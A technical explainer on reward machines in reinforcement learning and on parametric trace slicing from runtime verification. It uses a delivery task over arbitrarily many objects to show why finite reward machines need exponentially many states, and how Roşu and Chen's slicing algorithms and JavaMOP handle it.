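# Parametric trace slicing and first-order reward machines for tasks about arbitrary objects

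## Tasks about objects not known in advance, and the limits of a finite reward machine

A reward machine is a finite automaton that computes an agent's reward in reinforcement learning from the events of an episode. It lets a programmer specify a task with several stages, such as fetching coffee and then taking it to an office, in a form that the learning algorithm can inspect. A standard reward machine requires a fixed list of possible events, but for some tasks the programmer cannot write that list in advance. For example, a warehouse robot may be told to deliver whatever it picks up, including parcels whose numbers were unknown when the programmer wrote the task.

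Several fields have worked on this problem. Runtime verification checks a running system's behaviour against a formal requirement, and one of its techniques, parametric trace slicing, runs a separate copy of a checking program for each object that appears. Automata theory has register automata, which store identities in memory cells and compare them with later ones. In reinforcement learning, first-order reward machines allow conditions about "all" or "some" objects on their transitions. To judge what each of these adds, we first need to know where an ordinary reward machine fails, which a small delivery task is enough to show.

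### Reward that depends on history

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩, where S is a set of environment states, A is a set of actions, p(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. Many algorithms, including Q-learning, do this by estimating q(s, a), the expected value of that sum after taking action a in state s.

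The reward r depends on only one step, but many sensible tasks span several. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of opening a freezer, taking something out and closing the door again, where the reward should come only after the whole sequence. They therefore use a reward R: (S × A)⁺ × S → ℝ, a function of the entire history of states and actions. The best behaviour may then depend on the history too, so a policy based only on the current state can be suboptimal, and the number of possible histories grows with every step.

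A reward machine replaces the history with one of finitely many states. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from a set P of propositions, each of which stands for a high-level event that the agent can detect. A reward machine is then a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where

- U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ ∈ U is the initial one, and F is a finite set of terminal states outside U;
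- δᵤ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the state-transition function, which takes the current machine state and the set of propositions that are true at this step and returns the next machine state;
- δᵣ: U → [S × A × S → ℝ] assigns to each machine state an ordinary one-step reward function.

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ has the type U × 2^P → ℝ and returns a number directly. A simple reward machine is enough for the delivery task.

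The labelling function L: S × A × S → 2^P maps each environment step (s, a, s′) to the set of propositions that are true of that step, and the reward machine takes this set as input. L has no memory, so its output depends only on the current step.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give an example on a 12 by 9 grid in which the agent must visit a coffee machine and then an office. It starts at cell (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back to (4, 6) and goes down twice to the office at (4, 4). The labels along the way are { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}. The reward machine stays in u₀ on the first label, moves to u₁ on the second, stays there for the next two, and on the last label reaches its accepting state and gives a reward of 1. The agent is at (4, 6) twice, and should head for the coffee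 machine the first time and the office the second. It can't distinguish the two visits by position alone, but it can by the machine's state, which is u₀ on the first visit and u₁ on the second.

The agent therefore has to observe the product state ⟨s, u⟩, which pairs the environment state with the machine's state. Over S × U, the reward depends only on the current step, so the problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy over product states earns the same expected return in that process as in the original problem, which means standard algorithms apply unchanged.

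The machine's structure can also speed up learning. Suppose the agent takes action a in s and lands in s′. If the machine had been in any other state ū, its next state would have been δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)) and the reward would have been δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′). Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), a method that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced, uses this to give the learner one experience for every machine state after each real step. An agent that enters the office without coffee then learns something about how to reach the office, which will be useful once it has coffee. CRM requires an off-policy learner, one that can use experience its own policy did not generate. With tabular Q-learning, it still converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often.

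### Temporal logic over finite traces

A common alternative to drawing a reward machine by hand is to write the requirement in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) and let a program build the automaton. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, build LTLf formulas from propositions with "not", "and" and two temporal operators. The formula ○φ is true at an instant if there is a next instant and φ holds there. The formula φ₁ U φ₂ is true at instant i if φ₂ holds at some instant j ≥ i in the trace and φ₁ holds at every instant from i up to but excluding j. Two abbreviations are especially common in practice. ◇φ, "eventually φ", stands for true U φ, and □φ, "always φ", stands for ¬◇¬φ.

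Some familiar formulas change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, □◇φ means that φ recurs forever, but on a finite one it means only that φ holds at the last instant. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that the formula becomes interesting again with a condition between the two operators. The formula □(ψ → ◇φ) requires that whenever ψ holds, φ holds at that instant or later in the trace. A delivery requirement needs this pattern.

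Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, which can serve as a monitor, a program that reads the trace event by event and reports whether the trace so far satisfies the formula. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) restates the known result that the construction is, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Camacho and colleagues use these automata to build a reward machine. They start with a list of formulas, each with its own reward, build one automaton per formula, and run the automata in parallel. The combined machine gives the k-th reward on every step that takes the k-th automaton into an accepting state. If the automata have m₁, …, mₙ states, the combined machine has at most m₁ × … × mₙ states.

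LTLf has exactly the expressive power of first-order logic over finite traces. The quantifiers in that logic, "for every" and "there is", range over instants of time, so they cannot be used to say "for every parcel".

### The delivery task

Events in the delivery task have the form pick(x) or deliver(x), where x identifies an object. At most one event occurs at each time step, and the trace is the finite sequence of events so far. An object is pending if the agent has picked it up and has not delivered it since. Events that pick up an object already pending or deliver one that is not pending have no effect. A trace satisfies the task if no object is pending at its end.

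With two known objects, a and b, a finite machine can do this by using the set of pending objects as its state:

| Pending now | pick(a) | pick(b) | deliver(a) | deliver(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | {a} | {b} | ∅ | ∅ |
| {a} | {a} | {a, b} | ∅ | {a} |
| {b} | {a, b} | {b} | {b} | ∅ |
| {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} | {b} | {a} |

On the trace pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a), the machine goes from ∅ to {a}, then to {a, b}, then to {b}. The trace fails the task because object b is still pending. Adding deliver(b) would satisfy the task, but adding a second deliver(a) would leave the machine in {b}.

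To turn the automaton into a reward machine, the programmer adds a proposition "end" that becomes true when the episode ends. The machine then moves to a terminal state and gives a reward of 1 if it was in state ∅ and 0 otherwise.

In LTLf the same task is the conjunction of □(pick(a) → ◇deliver(a)) and □(pick(b) → ◇deliver(b)). Each conjunct needs a two-state automaton that tracks whether its object is pending, and the product of the two automata has the four states of the table. Camacho and colleagues allow propositions to be written in relational notation, such as pick(a), but pick(a) and pick(b) are still unrelated symbols in both the logic and the machine, so someone must add a third conjunct for a third object.

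### Why n objects need 2^n states

The product construction shows that 2^n states are enough for n objects. A short proof shows that no machine can work with fewer.

If two sets of objects P and Q differ, one contains an object that the other lacks, so we can name them such that some object x is in Q but not in P. Suppose the agent picks up exactly the members of P in one history and exactly the members of Q in another, and then in both cases delivers each member of P once and does nothing else. The first trace satisfies the task because no object is left pending. The second fails because x is never delivered, and delivering members of P that are not in Q has no effect, since they were never pending. A deterministic machine that was in the same state after both sets of pickups would give both traces the same verdict, and would be wrong about one of them. The machine therefore needs a different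 state for each pending set. With n objects, the agent can make any of the 2^n subsets pending, so the machine has at least 2^n states.

This is an instance of the classical theorem that the smallest deterministic automaton for a requirement has exactly one state for each class of histories that no continuation can separate. The number of states is 4 for two objects, as in the table, 1,024 for ten, and 1,048,576 for twenty. These counts exclude the reward machine's terminal state. The result does not depend on the lenient rule about stray deliveries. If delivering an object that is not pending counted as a failure, the same continuation would still separate P from Q, and the machine would need one extra state for "failed".

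The argument assumes that events are the machine's only source of information. If the environment state already contains an inventory of pending objects, the reward at the end of the episode is an ordinary one-step function, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that one machine state suffices for any such reward. The 2^n combinations are then in S instead of U, so the agent's learning problem is no smaller.

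Limiting how many objects the agent can carry reduces the number of states. If the agent can hold only one object at a time and must deliver it before picking up another, the only possible pending sets are ∅ and the n sets with a single member, so n + 1 states are enough. For ten objects, that is 11 states instead of 1,024. With room for two objects, the ten-object task needs 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 states, and with room for three it needs 176. For any fixed capacity, the number of states grows polynomially in n rather than exponentially.

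A small carrying capacity does not always keep the machine small. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) studies a grid world, also called Delivery, in which the agent can carry only one box at a time but must bring every box on the map to a station. The machine has to track which boxes the agent has already dealt with, and these can be any subset, so N boxes require 2^N states. In the delivery task defined above, by contrast, the agent has no obligation to deliver an object it never touches, and the machine keeps no record of objects already delivered.

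Levina and colleagues tested how such machines affect a learner on grids of 10 by 10 cells with two to eight boxes. Ordinary reward machines for more than five boxes exceeded the available 16 GiB of memory. This failure probably owes more to how the machines were constructed than to the 2^N bound, since 2^6 is only 64. The translation used to build them unfolds a compact description of the task along every possible order of completion and can produce many equivalent states. The running time of CRM is better evidence of the burden on a learner. It grew exponentially with the number of subtasks because CRM generates one artificial experience per machine state.

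Levina and colleagues also found that some of those experiences are false. Once the agent has collected a box, the box disappears from the map, and visiting the empty cell again no longer produces the collection event. The learner may still train on an experience that pairs the empty cell with a machine state in which the box is waiting, which could never happen. The same problem arises in the delivery task wherever the environment shows which objects lie on the floor. Their remedy is to learn one low-level policy per subtask, so that the amount of low-level learning grows linearly with N, but the method still needs a complete list of the subtasks at the start.

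### An infinite alphabet and infinitely many histories

Now let the supply of objects be unlimited. Two separate things go wrong.

With a proposition for every possible object, P and the alphabet of events become infinite, so a programmer can no longer write δᵤ as a finite table. In practice the problem appears earlier, in the labelling function L. When parcel 4711 arrives, L can report the event only if somebody has already provided a proposition for that parcel.

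The number of histories that the machine must distinguish also becomes infinite. If a machine has m states and 2^n exceeds m, two different pending sets among n objects must lead to the same state, and the machine gives the wrong verdict on one of them. A machine with 1,000 states therefore fails with ten objects, which have 1,024 possible pending sets.

Either obstacle can occur without the other. The task "pick up at least one object" has infinitely many possible events, but the objects' identities do not matter, so the labelling function can map every pick(x) to a single proposition, and a two-state machine is enough. Now suppose that all objects are identical tokens, that the only events are "pick" and "deliver", and that the agent must make exactly as many deliveries as pickups. The alphabet needs only two symbols, but the machine has to remember how many tokens are outstanding, and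 that number has no upper limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues use counting as their example of what a reward machine cannot do, because the machine can distinguish histories only by properties that regular expressions can state. Beyond these, the agent would need an external memory. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, add parametrised conditions to the list of what ordinary reward machines cannot express.

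Adding a stack or counters to the machine helps only with the second obstacle. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack and compares the result with counting reward automata, an earlier extension that adds counters. A single counter of outstanding objects fails on the delivery task. On pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a) deliver(a), it goes up to two and back to zero, although b is still pending. It would give the right answer if the labelling function suppressed the second deliver(a), but the labelling function sees only one step, so it cannot know that a is no longer pending. A stack gives access only to its top item, but the agent may deliver objects in any order. A machine with two or more counters is as powerful as a general computer, so in principle it could encode the whole pending set as a number, provided that each identity reached it spelled out in symbols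 from a finite alphabet. According to the same paper, this power can make learning require significantly more computation.

With an unlimited supply of objects, the n + 1 states of the variant with a carrying capacity of one also become infinitely many, because pick(a), pick(b), pick(c) and so on each require a different delivery. But the machine only has to store one identity at a time, so a single memory cell that can hold an arbitrary value would be enough. The general task requires storing a set of identities with no fixed size, so a formalism may handle the capacity-one variant well and still be unable to handle the general task.

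Current definitions still assume a finite list of propositions. Among papers from October and November 2026, Parac and colleagues include a finite set of propositions in their definition of the decision process, and Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, include one in the reward machine itself. In *RM-VLM*, a language model derives the propositions from an English description of the task, and a vision-language model acts as the labelling function and detects them in images. This removes much of the manual work, but the list is still complete before the agent starts to learn. Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025) had already noted in *FORM* that a fixed set of observable events makes it hard to reuse a reward machine in an environment with a different number of objects.

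### Three questions for each formalism

The delivery task suggests three questions to put to any proposed replacement for the finite machine.

The domain of a specification is the set of objects it may range over. It could be a finite list that the programmer fixes in advance, a finite list that becomes available when an episode starts, or an unlimited supply of objects. The second case is easy to mistake for the third, because a specification that names no object can look fully general and still need the complete list of objects when it is evaluated.

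If the trace so far is pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a) and the next event is pick(c), the formalism has to start tracking c, a fresh identity that it made no earlier provision for. An identity is locally fresh if it is absent from the values currently in memory, and globally fresh if it is absent from the whole trace. In a machine that stores only pending objects, a is locally fresh again after deliver(a), but not globally fresh. Local freshness is enough for the delivery task, because delivered objects and untouched objects should be treated the same way. A rule that no object may be picked up twice would require global freshness, so the machine would have to remember every object the agent has ever handled.

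A monitor that only issues verdicts can store its memory in any form, but a learning agent needs that memory as part of the product state. Otherwise the same situation will sometimes earn a reward and sometimes not, for no reason that the agent can see. With ten known objects, the memory is one of 1,024 machine states, which a table can hold. With an unlimited supply of objects, the memory is a set of identities that grows and shrinks during the episode. A table of values over S × U then has infinitely many rows, and CRM cannot finish generating one experience for every machine state.

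## Parametric trace slicing: one copy of a monitor for each binding

The four-state machine for objects a and b in the delivery task combines two copies of a two-state machine, and neither copy affects the other. Parametric trace slicing uses this independence. The programmer writes the two-state machine once, without naming any object, and a general algorithm starts a copy for each object when that object first appears in an event.

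Grigore Roşu and Feng Chen of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign first described the method in a technical report, *Parametric Trace Slicing and Monitoring* (2008), and then in a 2009 conference paper. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (Roşu and Chen, 2011) gives the full theory with proofs.

### Iterators in Java programs

The original motivation was checking Java programs. An iterator is an object that steps through the elements of a collection, and a program may have many collections with several iterators over each. The program should not modify a collection while an iterator is partway through it. Java usually raises an error if it does, but this isn't guaranteed in programs with several threads, so a separate monitor is useful.

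The event create(v, i) occurs when the program creates iterator i over collection v, update(v) when it modifies v, and next(i) when it requests another element from i. If there were only one collection and one iterator, every violation would match the regular expression `create next* update+ next`, which means a creation, any number of uses of the iterator, at least one update to the collection, and then another use.

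With more objects, the events of different iterators are mixed together, as in this trace from Roşu and Chen:

create(v1, i1) next(i1) create(v1, i2) update(v1) next(i1)

A monitor that ignored the identities would read "create next create update next", which does not match the expression, so it would miss the violation. Sorting the events by pairs of objects fixes this. The pair v1 and i1 gets "create next update next", which matches, and the pair v1 and i2 gets "create update", which does not.

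Sorting the events is hard because most of them specify only part of a pair. The event update(v1) has no iterator but belongs to both pairs, and next(i1) has no collection. Sorting therefore requires a precise rule for when such an event belongs to a given pair.

### Bindings and slices

A specification has a set X of parameters and a possibly infinite set V of values. A binding θ is a partial function from X to V, so it gives a value to some, all or none of the parameters. The empty binding ⊥ gives a value to none. A parametric event e⟨θ⟩ is an event name e together with a binding θ. An event without data, such as "end" in the delivery task, carries ⊥.

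Take a warehouse with a parameter r for robots and a parameter p for parcels. The binding that maps r to r1 and p to p1 can be shortened to (r1, p1), and the binding that maps only r to r1 can be shortened to (r1). Roşu and Chen use three notions to compare bindings:

- Two bindings are compatible if they agree on every parameter to which both give a value. The bindings (r1) and (p1) are compatible because they have no parameter in common, but (r1, p1) and (r1, p2) disagree about p.
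- A binding θ′ is less informative than θ, written θ′ ⊑ θ, if θ gives the same value to every parameter that has a value in θ′. For example, (r1) ⊑ (r1, p1). The definition allows equality, so every binding also counts as less informative than itself, and ⊥ is less informative than all of them.
- The least upper bound of two compatible bindings, written θ ⊔ θ′, contains all the values in either. For example, (r1) ⊔ (p1) = (r1, p1).

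The slice of a trace τ for a binding θ, written τ↾θ, then has a two-line definition, where ε is the empty trace:

- ε↾θ = ε
- (τ e⟨θ′⟩)↾θ = (τ↾θ) e if θ′ ⊑ θ, and τ↾θ otherwise

An event enters the slice if its binding is less informative than θ, and the slice keeps only the event's name. An ordinary monitor can therefore read the slice as a sequence of names.

Suppose that robot r1 charges its battery, receives two parcels and delivers one:

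charge(r1) assign(r1, p1) assign(r1, p2) deliver(p1)

| Event | Binding | In the slice for (r1, p1)? | In the slice for (r1, p2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| charge(r1) | (r1) | yes | yes |
| assign(r1, p1) | (r1, p1) | yes | no, p differs |
| assign(r1, p2) | (r1, p2) | no, p differs | yes |
| deliver(p1) | (p1) | yes | no, p differs |

The slice for (r1, p1) is "charge assign deliver", and the slice for (r1, p2) is "charge assign". The charge appears in both because it concerns the robot regardless of what the robot carries.

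The slice for (r1) alone is just "charge". Both assignments involve r1, but their bindings are more informative than (r1), so the definition leaves them out. Roşu and Chen stress that this exclusion is necessary. If the slice for (r1) contained the assignments, it would mix events of different parcels in one sequence, which slicing is meant to prevent.

### The binder Λ and the delivery task

Roşu and Chen define an ordinary property P as a function from traces of event names to a set C of verdicts, such as "match", "fail" and "don't know". The binder Λ (capital lambda) turns P into a parametric property:

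(ΛX. P)(τ)(θ) = P(τ↾θ)

The verdict for a binding is P applied to its slice. The result for a trace is therefore a function from bindings to verdicts.

For the delivery task, let D be a machine with two states, "idle" and "pending". It starts in "idle", moves to "pending" on "pick" and returns to "idle" on "deliver". A "deliver" in "idle" or a "pick" in "pending" changes nothing. D reports "satisfied" in "idle" and "unsatisfied" in "pending". The whole task is then

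Λx. D

or, in temporal logic, Λx. □(pick → ◇deliver). Neither version names an object, so a third object needs no third conjunct. After pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a), the verdicts are:

| Binding of x | Slice | State of D | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | pick deliver | idle | satisfied |
| b | pick | pending | unsatisfied |
| c, not yet seen | empty | idle | satisfied |

A second deliver(a) would enter only the slice for a, where it would have no effect. Object b would stay pending, so slicing avoids the mistake that a single counter of outstanding objects makes on this trace.

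The task also needs one overall verdict, which Λ does not give, so a separate rule has to combine the verdicts for the individual bindings. Roşu and Chen warn against reading Λx as "for every x", because a programmer may choose to describe bad behaviour, as in the iterator example. A match is then a violation, so no binding should match. *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (2017) gives the natural rule for good behaviour, which accepts a trace if the slice for every binding that the trace induces is acceptable. This rule correctly rejects the trace above, which fails the delivery task because of b.

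The event "end" marks the end of the episode. It carries the empty binding, which is less informative than every other binding, so "end" is in every slice. On "end", D can move from "idle" to a final state "done" and from "pending" to a final state "failed". Before "end", a pending object is only an unfinished obligation, since the agent may still deliver it.

One of Roşu and Chen's own examples is almost the same task. A procedure may acquire resources, and it must release each one before it ends. The base property is the regular expression `(begin (ε | acquire (acquire | release)* release) end)*`, and their trace is

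begin acquire(r1) acquire(r2) acquire(r1) release(r1) end begin acquire(r2) release(r2) end

where r1 and r2 are now resources. The slice for r1 is "begin acquire acquire release end begin end", which matches. The slice for r2 is "begin acquire end begin acquire release end", and a monitor can report its failure at the first "end", when the procedure finishes without having released r2. Releasing r2 during the second call does not undo the failure.

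### Algorithm A: building every slice in one pass

The definition of a slice is enough to compute one from a recorded trace, but a monitor has to work while the trace is still growing. It cannot prepare a slice for each object in advance because it does not know which objects will appear. Roşu and Chen's algorithm A reads each event once and keeps two things up to date, a set Θ of known bindings and a table T that holds the slice for each of them. At the start, Θ contains only ⊥, and T(⊥) is the empty trace. When an event e⟨θ⟩ arrives, the algorithm does the following:

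1. It combines θ with every known binding that is compatible with it. The resulting set always includes θ itself, because θ ⊔ ⊥ = θ.
2. For each binding θ′ in this set, it finds the most informative known binding that is less informative than or equal to θ′. It copies that binding's slice, appends e, and stores the result as T(θ′).
3. It adds any new bindings to Θ.

On the warehouse trace, the table develops like this, with a dash where there is no entry yet:

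| After | ⊥ | (r1) | (p1) | (r1, p1) | (r1, p2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the start | ε | – | – | – | – |
| charge(r1) | ε | charge | – | – | – |
| assign(r1, p1) | ε | charge | – | charge assign | – |
| assign(r1, p2) | ε | charge | – | charge assign | charge assign |
| deliver(p1) | ε | charge | deliver | charge assign deliver | charge assign |

When assign(r1, p1) arrives, the pair (r1, p1) has no entry. The known bindings below it are ⊥ and (r1). Since (r1) is more informative, the new slice starts as a copy of (r1)'s slice, "charge". If it started empty, the robot's earlier charge would be missing. The slice for (r1, p2) also starts as a copy of (r1)'s slice. It doesn't use the entry for (r1, p1), because the two pairs have different parcels.

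The last event, deliver(p1), combines with ⊥ to give (p1) and with (r1) to give (r1, p1). Since (p1) is new, it starts from the empty slice of ⊥. The binding (r1, p1) already has an entry and is its own most informative predecessor, so the algorithm appends "deliver" to its existing slice.

Suppose a second robot now charges. The event charge(r2) creates an entry for (r2) and one for (r2, p1), although no event has linked that robot to that parcel. The slice for (r2, p1) is "deliver charge". The algorithm might need this slice later, for instance if assign(r2, p1) follows, because the separate slices for (r2) and (p1) contain only "charge" and "deliver" respectively and don't show which came first.

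Roşu and Chen prove that no binding in step 2 receives the same event twice, which would happen if it took its slice from another binding that the loop had just updated. Θ always contains the least upper bound of any compatible bindings in it, so no binding takes its slice from a different binding updated in the same round. The loop can therefore visit the bindings in any order, and the updates could even run in parallel on one shared table.

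Their first theorem states that algorithm A is correct. After any trace τ, Θ contains exactly ⊥, the bindings that occur in the trace, and all combinations of compatible ones. The table holds the slice for each binding in Θ. For any other binding θ, the slice τ↾θ is the table's entry for the most informative binding in Θ that θ extends.

The last part makes a finite table enough to answer questions about infinitely many objects. This part holds because every event in the slice for θ has a binding below θ, so these bindings are all compatible and have a least upper bound. That bound is in Θ and is below θ. An event's binding is below θ exactly when it is below the bound, so θ and the bound have the same slice. In the warehouse example, if no event has mentioned parcel p9, the slice for r1 and p9 together is the same as the slice for r1 alone, namely "charge".

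### Algorithm B: a monitor's state in place of its slice

Slices grow with the trace, but a monitor does not need to reread its slice at every step. Roşu and Chen define a monitor as a set of states S with an initial state ι, a transition function σ that takes a state and an event name to the next state, and an output function γ that takes a state to a verdict. The set S may be infinite. Algorithm B has the same structure as algorithm A, but its table Δ stores a monitor state for each binding instead of a slice. Where algorithm A appends an event to a copied slice, algorithm B applies σ to a copied state:

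Δ(θ′) ← σ(Δ(θ″), e)

Here θ″ is the most informative known binding below or equal to θ′. A second table holds the verdict γ(Δ(θ′)). *RV-Monitor*, which presents a tool derived from the same line of work, explains the relation between the two algorithms similarly, saying that there is conceptually one trace per binding but that an efficient system keeps one monitor instance per binding instead.

The rule for new bindings matters most because a monitor's state is its only record of the past. Suppose a robot must charge before it is assigned a parcel, and someone must then deliver the parcel. The base machine starts in "uncharged" and moves through "charged" and "assigned" to "delivered". Further charges leave the last three states unchanged, and any other out-of-order event leads to "failed". After charge(r1), the monitor for (r1) is in "charged". When assign(r1, p1) arrives, the new monitor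 for (r1, p1) starts in "charged" and moves to "assigned". If it started in "uncharged" instead, it would move to "failed" even though r1 had charged.

The delivery task has only one parameter, so the only binding below a new object's is ⊥. Suppose the trace so far is pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a) and the next event is pick(c). The algorithm finds no entry for c, copies the state "idle" from the monitor for ⊥, and applies "pick" to reach "pending". Neither the machine nor the list of events needs to include c in advance. The labelling function still has to report c's identity with the event, but it can use a single event form, pick(x).

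The monitor for ⊥ can also leave its initial state. If the task allowed pickups only while the warehouse is open, the machine would read a data-free event "open", which might come hours before anyone picks up c. The monitor for ⊥ reads this event when it happens, and c's monitor later starts from the resulting state.

Slicing creates a new monitor only when an identity is globally fresh, meaning it has not appeared earlier in the trace. After deliver(a), the monitor for a stays in the table in state "idle", and another pick(a) updates that same monitor. The delivery task does not need this memory, but it lets slicing express the rule that no object may be picked up twice, using a base machine that fails on the second "pick". The table must keep an entry for every object ever seen, unless the implementation can safely discard some.

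Algorithm B also means that no one has to list the 2^n combinations of pending objects in a specification. The programmer writes two states, however many objects there are. After events about ten objects, the table holds ten copies of D, plus the one for ⊥. The ten copies can still be in any of 1,024 combinations of states, but these are now possible contents of the table.

Roşu and Chen define a parametric monitor ΛX. M, whose state is a function from all possible bindings to states of the base monitor M. If the parameters can take infinitely many values, this state space is infinite, and they point out that it cannot even be enumerated. In their second theorem, they prove that algorithm B, which keeps only a finite table, is equivalent to ΛX. M, so both give the same verdict for every binding after every trace. Therefore, if M is a correct monitor for P, algorithm B is a correct monitor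 for ΛX. P.

### Algorithm C: finding the monitors that an event affects

Algorithm B searches all known bindings whenever an event arrives, which Roşu and Chen consider too slow for long traces. Algorithm C computes the same states with a better search. It adds an index U that lists, for each binding, all the known bindings that are strictly more informative. When an event e⟨θ⟩ arrives, it proceeds as follows:

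1. If θ already has a monitor, it goes straight to step 4.
2. Otherwise it goes through the bindings strictly below θ, from more to less informative, and stops at the first that has a monitor. It creates a monitor for θ in the same state.
3. It goes through the bindings below θ again in the same order and uses U to find known bindings that are compatible with θ. If the combination of such a binding with θ has no monitor, it creates one, with a copy of the compatible binding's state.
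4. It sends e to the monitor for θ and to every monitor listed in U(θ).

When a binding gets a monitor, the algorithm also adds that binding to the lists of all the bindings below it, including those that don't have monitors yet. If θ is already known, the algorithm can safely go straight from step 1 to step 4, because θ has already been combined with every compatible binding. Steps 2 and 3 search in an order that ensures each new monitor copies its state from the most informative binding available.

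In the warehouse example, p1 has no monitor of its own when deliver(p1) arrives. The algorithm creates one in the same state as the monitor for ⊥, the only binding below (p1). Step 3 creates nothing, because the only combination it could produce, (r1, p1), already has a monitor. The algorithm added (r1, p1) to the list U(p1) when it processed the assignment, so step 4 sends "deliver" to the monitors for (p1) and (r1, p1). For another delivery of p1, the algorithm would go directly to those two monitors, however many other parcels were in the warehouse.

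In the one-parameter delivery task, step 3 can never create a monitor, because two different objects are never compatible. A later deliver(a) updates only the monitor for a. The data-free event "end" updates every monitor, because the list U(⊥) contains every object seen so far.

The third theorem states that if the tables of algorithms B and C agree before an event, they agree after it. They agree at the start, so they agree after every finite trace, and C, like B, gives each binding the verdict of P on its slice. Unlike B, C assumes that each event gives values to only finitely many parameters, because otherwise the search below θ might never end. Events in practice always meet this condition.

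### Why any base formalism works

The three algorithms don't depend on how the property is written. Algorithm A produces sequences of names, and B and C use only a monitor's initial state, transition function and output function, so any formalism that yields such a monitor works. Roşu and Chen illustrate this with the rule that a program should call an iterator's next() method only after checking that another element exists. They write the rule as a state machine, a regular expression and a temporal logic formula, and put the same Λi in front of each.

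The base monitor can also have infinitely many states. Suppose that every function in a program must release each lock as many times as it acquires it. Function calls can nest to any depth, so a finite machine cannot check this even for a single lock. A context-free grammar can describe the correct traces:

S → S begin S end | S acquire S release | ε

The monitor for this grammar uses a stack, so the table Δ stores one stack per lock. The events "begin" and "end" carry no data, so they belong to every slice. If the program first uses a lock three calls deep, that lock's monitor starts with a copy of the stack for ⊥, which already records the three open calls.

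Giving each object its own stack also avoids the difficulty a pushdown reward machine has with the delivery task, because one object's events are never pushed on top of another's.

The verdicts can be just as varied. In one of Roşu and Chen's examples, the monitor counts successes and failures for each kind of action a, and its verdict is the proportion of successes, a rational number between 0 and 1. This takes only two counters per action, and slicing keeps each action's counters separate.

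### Why Λ appears only at the top

Because P can be any function, it has no syntax into which a programmer could insert another Λ. A regular expression and a context-free grammar have different parts, so a general method cannot define what Λ would mean inside both. Roşu and Chen call this the main conceptual limitation of their approach. They add that many monitoring tools have the same limitation by design, because nested parameters are harder to understand and slow the monitor down. Some earlier systems, such as Eagle and RuleR, allow data anywhere in a specification but are somewhat slower.

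The method therefore cannot express a requirement such as "for every parcel there is a robot that inspects it", which needs "there is" inside "for every". Quantified event automata support such combinations.

Slicing has another limit, which follows from the independence of the copies. Compare these two traces:

- pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a) deliver(b)
- pick(a) deliver(a) pick(b) deliver(b)

The agent holds two objects at once only in the first trace, but in both traces the slices for a and b are "pick deliver" and the slice for ⊥ is empty. The two traces therefore get the same verdicts, whatever base property follows Λx. This means a rule against holding two objects at once cannot be expressed over these events, even if the base monitor has a stack or counters. The labelling function could fix this by also emitting a data-free event "pickup" with each pick. Every slice would then contain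 every pickup, and the monitor for a could detect a second one while a is pending.

The specification also covers only the objects that appear in events. The set V can be infinite, but the algorithms register an object only when an event mentions it. This suits the delivery task, but in the Delivery environment of Levina and colleagues the agent must also bring in boxes it has not yet approached. To include those boxes, a sliced monitor would need an event such as appear(x) for each one.

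A finite number of parameters can cover an unlimited number of objects. The delivery task has one parameter, x, which may take infinitely many values. Roşu and Chen's theory also permits infinitely many parameters, but their implementation requires a fixed list of parameters in each specification.

### JavaMOP

JavaMOP is the main implementation of these algorithms. It is the Java version of a framework for monitoring-oriented programming (MOP), in which programmers write requirements next to their code and a tool generates the monitors. JavaMOP accepts state machines, extended regular expressions, context-free grammars, and three kinds of temporal logic as base formalisms, and one of the temporal logics can refer to function calls and returns (Jin, Meredith and colleagues, *JavaMOP*, 2012).

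*An Overview of the MOP Runtime Verification Framework* (Meredith, Jin and colleagues, 2011) describes a specification called SafeEnum, which applies the iterator rule to enumerations (an older kind of iterator) over vectors (a type of list). The header declares two parameters, Vector v and Enumeration e. Event declarations then connect createE(v, e), updateV(v) and useE(e) to particular method calls in the program. The rest of the specification gives the base property, a state machine that mentions neither v nor e, and then the code to run when the property fails. JavaMOP translates all this into monitoring code, which a compiler inserts into the program. The core of the generated monitor is just one integer for the current state and, for each of the three events, an array of four numbers that gives the next state.

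Earlier versions of JavaMOP could handle only traces in which the first event of each slice gave a value to every parameter. They could not have monitored the warehouse rule, where charge(r1) comes before any parcel is known, or the lock rule, where "begin" usually comes before any lock. Copying the state of the most informative existing binding removed this restriction. JavaMOP also adds several optimisations to algorithm C to limit the overhead of keeping so many monitors.

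The theorems also leave open which of the many verdicts should be reported to the programmer when the algorithms are used. In an example from Meredith and colleagues, a program updates vector v1, then creates enumerations e1 and e2 over v1 and e3 over another vector, v2. It uses e3 and e1, updates v1 again, and then uses e1 and e2.

The pairs (v1, e1) and (v1, e2) break the rule, because the program uses e1 and e2 after updating v1, their underlying vector. But the slice for e3 alone, which contains only "useE", also fails, although the program used e3 correctly, because the state machine has no transition for "useE" before "createE". The slice for v1 and e3 is "updateV useE updateV", which also fails, even though e3 is unrelated to v1.

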